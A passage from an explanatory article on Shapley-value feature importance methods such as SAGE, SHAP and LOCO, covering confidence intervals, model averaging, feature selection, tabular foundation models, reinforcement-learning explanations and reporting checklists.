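| Finite data | 0.16 | More labelled cases |
| Fitted model | 1.00 | A better model |

The last row compares the SAGE value of −1 with the attainable value of 0. Whether the difference is an error depends on the target, and *xplainfi* distinguishes three: one trained model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the true relationship in the data. For the trained model, −1 is correct and only the first two rows matter. For the true relationship, the model is the largest source of error.

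### Confidence intervals

The coverage of a confidence interval is the proportion of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Covert and colleagues use the variation between passes to draw 95% intervals around SAGE values. *xplainfi* uses the variation between orders to determine when to stop, but does not provide these intervals for statistical inference because their coverage is unclear.

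Suppose the analyst in the example has 500 test cases and runs the 26,400 passes needed for a standard error of 0.05, using each case about 53 times. That standard error describes how closely the estimate for X1 matches the value for those 500 cases. Another 500 cases would give a different value, and the standard error from this variation is about 0.35. An interval based on the passes would therefore be about seven times too narrow for the population value.

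*xplainfi* can support conclusions about a learning algorithm by training the model repeatedly on different parts of the data and calculating an interval from the results. Because the training sets overlap, the results are not independent, and an ordinary standard error would shrink towards zero as the number of repetitions grew. Nadeau and Bengio's correction accounts for this dependence, and it almost doubles the standard error when there are 25 repetitions that each use 90% of the data for training.

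Intervals with theoretical guarantees exist for some attributions, including Gnasso's for Shapley effects with conditional removal. The method splits the data into three parts, estimates the feature distribution on two and calculates the attributions on the third, rotating the roles. It uses 30 random orders, 20 draws for each coalition and the split-batch correction. In simulations with five independent features and 500 cases, coverage was between 0.91 and 0.96, but these figures vary by about 0.02 by chance because only 100 datasets were simulated.

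The results are much worse for strongly correlated features. With a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, coverage fell to 0.73 and 0.68. In a separate experiment with the same correlation, coverage for X1 got worse as the amount of data grew:

| Cases | Reported standard error | Actual spread of the estimates | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
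| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when one feature nearly determines another. A simpler explanation may be chance variation in the sampled orders. In the model f(x) = 2x1 + x2 + x3, X1 adds 8.41 to the explained variance if it arrives before X2 but only 0.76 if it arrives after. The true value, 4.585, is the average of the two, because X1 comes first in half of all possible orders. If all the cases in each part of the data share one set of 30 orders, there are only 90 orders in total, and chance differences in how often X1 comes first produce an error of about 0.40. Adding cases does not reduce this error, and a standard error based on differences between cases does not include it. Combining 0.40 with the reported standard errors gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual spread.

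If this explanation is right, the problem is easy to fix by drawing new orders for each case, or by using every order together with its reverse so that X1 comes before X2 exactly half the time. Gnasso found that changing the number of orders made little difference, but tested this only with independent features, where X1 adds the same amount in every order. The paper instead recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated features, or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

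For the expectation game, Whitehouse and colleagues provide intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP under marginal removal. Errors in the estimated SHAP values affect both averages. For example, if a feature's true SHAP value is 0 for everyone but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean absolute SHAP will appear to be 0.08.

Whitehouse and colleagues' estimator adds two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the estimate of E[Y | X]. The remaining error depends on squares and products of these errors, which are much smaller. For mean squared SHAP, the errors in the SHAP values therefore only have to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). For mean absolute SHAP, they also smooth the kink at zero by replacing |φ| with |φ| × tanh(β|φ|). With β = 100, a SHAP value of 0.1 is practically unchanged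 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.0076. As the dataset grows, β has to increase fast enough for the smoothing to disappear but slowly enough to keep the other errors small.

If a feature is irrelevant for everyone, the usual formula for the interval breaks down because the leading part of the estimate's variance is zero. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which makes the interval valid but sometimes wider than necessary. They also assume a limit on how much more common a combination of values can be under marginal removal than in the real data. They call this assumption mild, but for two jointly normal features it holds only if the correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. The intervals might still work outside this range, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

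### Averaging models or averaging explanations

When the aim is to learn about the data, errors in the fitted model can matter more than sampling error. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) examines how model errors affect SAGE. It defines excess risk as the fitted model's expected loss minus that of the best possible model. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the error in a feature's SAGE value depends on how much the feature changes the excess risk of the coalitions it joins. In the three-feature example, the excess risk is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. Its Shapley shares are 0, 0.25 and 1, which are the amounts by which the SAGE values of 4, 0.75 and −1 fall short of the attainable values of 4, 1 and 0.

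Earlier theory, including that behind SPVIM, assumed that the excess risk soon becomes negligible. Paillard and colleagues doubt this for flexible models. They cite results showing that the error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of observations and d the number of features. Even at that rate, halving the error with 20 features would take over four million times as much data. Real problems may be easier if the outcome depends on a few underlying patterns.

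Training several models and averaging them can reduce the excess risk. Researchers can either average the models' SAGE values, or average their predictions and explain the combined model. Suppose two models use the correct weights for X1 and X2, but one gives X3 a weight of 1 and the other −1. X3 has a SAGE value of −1 in each model, so the average is also −1. In the combined model, the two weights cancel and X3 has the correct SAGE value of 0.

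The benefit is smaller when the models make similar mistakes, and combining the models does not reduce a mistake they all share. If ten models give X3 weights with mean 0 and variance 1, the SAGE value of X3 in the combined model averages −0.1 when the weights are independent, but −0.55 when each pair of weights has a correlation of 0.5.

Paillard and colleagues compared the two approaches on three artificial datasets with 20 features each, using neural networks and random forests. They treated importance values estimated from 100,000 cases as the truth and repeated the experiments with 100 random seeds. Explaining the combined model consistently gave more accurate SAGE values and generally separated relevant features from irrelevant ones better. For neural networks, averaging the separate explanations could give less variable results, but their bias and total error were larger.

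The choice matters less for the permutation test. In the three-feature example, its score for a feature is twice the product of the feature's weights in the model and in the outcome, so averaging the models' weights gives the same score as averaging their scores. In the experiments of Paillard and colleagues, combining models made the predictions much better but barely improved the permutation scores.

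They also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, from proteins in their blood. They kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest linear associations. A combination of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. SAGE required so much computation that they used only 1,024 test cases in each of five rounds. Averaging the individual models' explanations made the SAGE values more variable and assigned less importance to some proteins, especially IGFBP-1, which has a known link to insulin and fat mass.

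The true importances are unknown here, so the estimates can only be checked against known biology. Some of the difference also follows from efficiency, because a combined model that explains 62% of the variance has about 15% more credit to divide than models that explain 54%. If the hospital or company will use one of the individual models, the combined model's SAGE values describe the wrong model, even if they describe the data accurately.

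## Which question each game answers

A lender, an auditor and a medical researcher may all calculate Shapley values for the same model, but they need different payoffs. The table matches each of six common tasks with a payoff, a removal rule and the data required, where "labels" means the true outcomes.

| Task | Payoff | Removal rule | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one decision | The prediction for that input | Marginal for what the model used, conditional for what the known facts implied | Background cases, no labels |
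| Audit what drives a model's outputs | The output's variance, or mean absolute SHAP | Marginal to find features the model uses, conditional to find proxies | Background cases, no labels |
| Find features that hurt accuracy | The fixed model's reduction in loss | Conditional | New cases with labels |
| Rank a simulator's uncertain inputs | The output's variance | Conditional | Input distribution and simulator runs, no labels |
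| Learn about the data | The attainable reduction in loss | Conditional with a near-optimal model, or a new model for each subset | Cases with labels |
| Select features | The attainable loss of whole subsets, without Shapley values | A new model for each candidate subset | Cases with labels |

### Decisions, audits, faults and simulators

A rejected loan applicant may ask why their score was so low. The expectation game suits this question because it divides the gap between that applicant's score and the average score. The variance and loss games describe the whole population and can mislead here. In the three-feature example, X1 accounts for 76% of the variance but contributes nothing to the prediction for a person with x1 = 0. LossSHAP also cannot be used, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

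The applicant may also ask what to change. A counterfactual explanation answers this more directly than a SHAP value by describing a similar applicant whom the model would accept. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank suggests raising the balance to $14,000. If saving the money takes two years, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the model may treat a 34-year-old differently. So they attach conditions to such advice. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, savings of 100 marks would be enough as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a new job or another dependant might change the result.

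An auditor who wants to know what drives a model's outputs should leave accuracy out of the payoff. Suppose an independent feature with variance 1 has a weight of 1 in the outcome and 2 in the model. Its Shapley effect is 4, but its SAGE value is 0, because doubling the correct weight raises the loss as much as ignoring the feature. An auditor who relied on SAGE would overlook a feature that strongly affects the predictions. With marginal removal, mean absolute SHAP is easier to interpret than shares of variance, which can be negative.

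Finding features that make predictions worse requires the loss game and new labelled data, as the tests with corrupted features showed. Retraining the model without a suspect feature then tests whether deleting it would help, because the new model can shift weight to the remaining features.

For a simulator, the output itself is the quantity of interest, so the variance game needs no labels. The expectation game would explain why one simulated flood was high, but not which input makes flood heights uncertain. The loss game would compare the simulator with real floods, which is useful for checking the simulator but would mix its errors into the ranking.

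### Choosing a subset of features

People often rank features by Shapley value and keep the top few. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use counterexamples to warn against this practice. The Shapley axioms concern how to share credit among all the features, not how to choose which ones to keep.

A small case shows how these goals can conflict, even with exact values and the best possible models. Let Y = A + B + noise, where A and B are independent with variance 1. A third feature, P, is a noisy reading of their sum: P = A + B + error, where the error has variance 0.5. Under squared error, the attainable payoffs are as follows:

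| Features | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 1 |
| P alone | 1.6 |
| P with either A or B | 1.67 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A, B and P | 2 |

P has the highest Shapley value, 0.76, compared with 0.62 each for A and B. Keeping the top two features therefore means keeping P and either A or B, which reduces the loss by 1.67. The best pair is A and B, and P adds nothing to it. P ranks first because the Shapley value also counts coalitions in which A or B is missing, and these are irrelevant to an analyst who can keep both.

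No other ranking would solve the problem, because the best single feature is P but the best pair leaves P out. The right choice therefore depends on how many features the analyst can use. Shortcuts that change one feature at a time can fail too. Adding features one by one starts with P and leads to a pair worth only 1.67. Removing them one by one drops P first and finds the best pair, but then ends with A or B alone, which is worth 1, while P alone is worth 1.6. With only a few features, the analyst can train a model on every subset and compare the results.

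### Should a redundant feature score zero?

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) retrains the model without one feature and measures how much the loss rises. In the example above, P scores 0 and A and B score 0.33 each, so LOCO correctly identifies the redundant feature. In 2024, Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman compared LOCO with Shapley values in *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO*.

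Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, summarise their objections to Shapley values. One is statistical: the calculation relies on many subsets of features, and some of these may lead to poor estimates. Another is that the weighted average has no tangible meaning. The earlier pair of features with a correlation of 0.6, where Y = X1 + noise, illustrates this second objection:

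| Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss from the feature alone | 1 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| LOCO | 0.64 | 0 |
| Squared coefficient | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to the explained variance of 1, but no experiment that adds or removes X1 would change the loss by 0.82. LOCO has a simpler meaning, though correlation affects it as well. X1 scores 0.64 instead of 1 because X2 can partly replace it.

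Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect correlation distortion and propose axioms to remove it. The axioms require a feature's importance to be zero exactly when E[Y | X] does not depend on that feature, to stay the same whatever its correlation with the other features, and to equal its squared coefficient when the outcome is linear. These axioms give the last row of the table. However, the analyst has to know how the outcome behaves for combinations of X1 and X2 that rarely occur, which is difficult when the correlation is strong.

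Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that everyone wants to remove the effect of correlation. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information about its price. A researcher studying unique contributions would want to discount both, while someone who only wants useful predictors would not. They therefore propose a single "minimal axiom" that a feature should have zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known.

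The axiom links importance to hypothesis testing. Statisticians have tests for whether a feature adds information beyond the others, and some of these tests limit the proportion of false discoveries. Choosing the ten highest-ranked features does not limit that proportion. When researchers test many features, some will appear important by chance, so *xplainfi* recommends correcting for the number of tests. It suggests stricter corrections for confirming a hypothesis than for exploring data.

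SAGE with conditional removal violates the minimal axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two normal features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended only on the first. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 10,000 cases and repeated the experiment 100 times. SAGE gave the second feature a clearly non-zero importance. The exact Shapley share of the second feature is 18%, so more data would not remove this effect.

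They also prove that several methods estimate the same quantity as LOCO. In the correlated pair, retraining without X1 raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.64, an increase of 0.64. Keeping the model and replacing X1 with a fresh draw from its distribution given X2 raises the loss from 1 to 2.28, and half of that increase is also 0.64. The average squared difference between the predictions with and without X1 is 0.64 too. They conclude that the distinction between variance-based and loss-based methods is artificial.

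That conclusion applies to the best possible predictor, but for a flawed model the methods again give different scores. In the three-feature example, the squared difference in predictions gives the irrelevant X3 a score of 1. Averaging X3 out and comparing losses gives −1, and replacing it with fresh draws gives 0. The distinction therefore still matters when examining a particular model.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that marginal SAGE is better suited than conditional SAGE to finding unique information, because a well-trained model learns to ignore features that add nothing. They report that experiments with boosted trees, random forests and neural networks support this. But the argument depends on successful training, and training did not succeed in the three-feature example.

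Marginal SAGE can also give zero to a feature that has unique information. Let Y = X1 − 0.5X2 + noise, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5 and the model is optimal. Using X2 alone with its weight of −0.5 raises the loss by 0.25, and adding it after X1 lowers the loss by 0.25. The marginal SAGE value of X2 averages these two changes and is 0, although retraining without X2 would raise the loss by 0.19. A marginal SAGE value of zero is therefore not enough reason to discard a feature.

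### When sharing credit is the aim

Sometimes a researcher wants correlated features to share credit. Suppose an outcome depends on the average of two blood pressure readings with a correlation of 0.9. Dropping either reading raises the loss by only about 0.05, since the other can nearly replace it, but dropping both raises it by 0.95. LOCO gives each reading about 0.05, which makes blood pressure look unimportant. The Shapley value gives each reading 0.475, so their total shows how much blood pressure matters. Treating the two readings as one feature also works if the researcher knows in advance which measurements belong together.

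Vasil Yasenov and Nicholas Adams-Cohen make this case in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026). They distinguish four kinds of importance, all defined by the best possible predictor. Their example is Y = Z·W + noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal features, and a third feature, Q, is correlated with Z but plays no part in producing Y. With a correlation of 0.9, the values are:

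| Importance | What it measures | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether the best prediction needs the feature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marginal | Gain from the feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | Gain when the feature comes last | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | Average gain over all orders | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

"Marginal" and "conditional" here refer to when a feature is added, not to the rule for removing features. Q receives Shapley credit because it helps when W is known and Z is missing. If Z is an expensive scan and Q a cheap blood test, this is useful to know, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not regard the credit as an error.

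Each kind of importance suits a different decision. Structural importance suits a researcher who only wants to know whether a feature belongs in the prediction. Marginal importance helps to screen cheap measurements or find substitutes when other features are unavailable. Conditional importance is better for deciding whether to pay for one more measurement. Shapley importance is for dividing credit among several measurements of the same underlying thing.

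### How well LOCO and SAGE recover known importances

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen then tested how accurately different models recover these quantities from data. They estimated conditional importance with LOCO, Shapley importance with conditional SAGE, and marginal importance by comparing a single-feature model with a constant. For structural importance, they used the top-ranked features from each of the three methods.

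Two of the six models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, were tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take labelled cases as context and make predictions without further training. The other four were an elastic net and three boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). The simulations covered linear outcomes, outcomes with thresholds, other nonlinear outcomes and pure interactions. They had 200 or 1,000 training cases, 10 or 50 features, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of features. Each of the 48 combinations ran 50 times, but SAGE required so much computation that it ran only with 10 features.

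The table shows the results for pure interactions. "Found" is the proportion of truly important features among those selected, when the method is given the number to select. "Order" is the rank correlation between the estimated and true importances, leaving out features that are pure noise.

| Model | LOCO, found | LOCO, order | SAGE, found | SAGE, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.819 | 0.734 | 0.956 | 0.739 |
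| TabICLv2 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 0.948 | 0.719 |
| XGBoost | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.889 | 0.590 |
| LightGBM | 0.805 | 0.683 | 0.923 | 0.676 |
| CatBoost | 0.829 | 0.710 | 0.953 | 0.699 |
| Elastic net | 0.365 | −0.079 | 0.362 | −0.012 |

SAGE scores higher than LOCO for finding features, but the scores are not directly comparable because the LOCO figures include the harder cases with 50 features and the two methods have different targets. A correlated proxy counts as important for SAGE but not for LOCO.

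The elastic net failed with both methods because it cannot represent a product of two features. On linear outcomes, it was among the best models, and all six models found at least 93% of the important features with LOCO and 96% with SAGE. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 for LOCO, but only 0.72 to 0.77 for SAGE.

Part of that gap comes from the design of the test. With 10 features, six are pure noise, and two of the other four have exactly equal importance in the linear case. Estimates almost never tie, so even an ordering that is correct apart from this pair gives a rank correlation of about 0.95. The four true Shapley values are also close together when the feature correlation is 0.9, ranging from 0.41 to 0.60, and each SAGE estimate used only 128 test cases.

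Models that predicted better did not always give better feature importances. On pure interactions, the foundation models' avoidable error was 22% and 27% of the outcome's variance, compared with 40% to 55% for the boosted trees. But with 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, LOCO found about 75% of the important features with boosted trees, 67% with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2.

Real applications are harder than these simulations. The features were all normally distributed, and SAGE could draw missing values from their true distribution, which a researcher usually has to estimate. The selection test also gave each method the correct number of important features, and choosing that number is a large part of the problem in practice.

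### The same choice for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The features are what the agent observes, such as the numbers on a road sign. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines three payoffs: the probability of an action, the agent's expected total future reward (its expected return), and an estimate of that expected return.

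In one example, a self-driving car follows signs that show a direction and a distance. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles. The car turns right, although the route to the left is equally long. The second sign points left and shows 2 miles. Turning left there takes the car to the destination, while turning right takes it off the map and ends the trip.

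For the action payoff, Beechey and colleagues hide part of the sign and average the car's actions over the junctions that match the visible part. The direction or the distance alone identifies the junction. When both are hidden, the car could be at either junction, so the probability of turning right is 50%.

For the expected return, the car has to act on this partial information at that junction, but it sees every other sign in full. For the estimated return, the car's behaviour does not change, and an observer predicts its return from the visible part of the sign.

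| Junction | Payoff | Sign hidden | Direction, distance or both visible | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First | Expected return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Estimated return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | Expected return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second | Estimated return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

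At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect its return, since both routes are equally good. The estimate still falls from 8.5 to 8, because the sign shows that the car is at the junction farther from its destination. At the second junction, a car that cannot see the sign earns 9 half the time and −1 half the time, or 4 on average. The sign is therefore worth 5 points, split equally between direction and distance.

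An engineer who wants to know why the car turned right needs the first payoff, while one deciding which sensors matter for performance needs the second. Using the estimated return instead can hide which features matter. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the estimated return is 0 in every position and no square gets any credit. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent will lose unless it sees the threat. Beechey and colleagues find that the opponent's two marks receive the most credit when the payoff is the expected return.

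The action and estimate payoffs are both expectation games on different outputs of the agent or observer. The expected return is closer to the loss game because it depends on what happens in the world. It is also the hardest of the three to calculate, because each combination of situation and hidden features creates a new agent whose return has to be estimated separately. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reduce this work in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* by training a single model to estimate the return for any combination of situation and known features.

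### What to report with a Shapley explanation

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that attribute single predictions. Three items define the question: the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature and how the chart displays it, and the baseline for comparison. Four describe the method: the removal rule, the coalition sampling method, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error. The last three concern the evidence: a check that the attributions change when the model changes, a measure of how faithful or stable they are, and any known problems that apply.

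Its example is a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 features. The report lists the probability of default as the output, marginal removal as the rule, and 1,000 training cases as the reference. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects their attributions. Sampling error is given as zero because TreeSHAP's calculation is exact. This is true for those 1,000 cases, but a different 1,000 would give slightly different values.

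A report of attributions for a whole population should also give the total that the values divide and the payoff with no features known. For the loss game, it should name the loss function and state whether the labelled cases were used to train the model. It should also state whether the values describe one fitted model, a learning algorithm or the data.

A checklist mainly helps other researchers, whereas the explanation cards of Günther and colleagues are for the people who receive an explanation. The cards make the provider of the explanation responsible for stating which conclusions are safe to draw from it. The card for the heart disease model shows how far predictions change when one feature varies. For a given patient, it also plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, so the doctor can check whether that patient's value is typical.

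Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Article 86 gives people affected by some decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. A card does not guarantee compliance, and European standards bodies are still working out the technical details.

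A card for the SAGE values in the three-feature example could state that they divide the fall in mean squared error on new data, and that X3's negative value does not show how changing X3 would affect the outcome.
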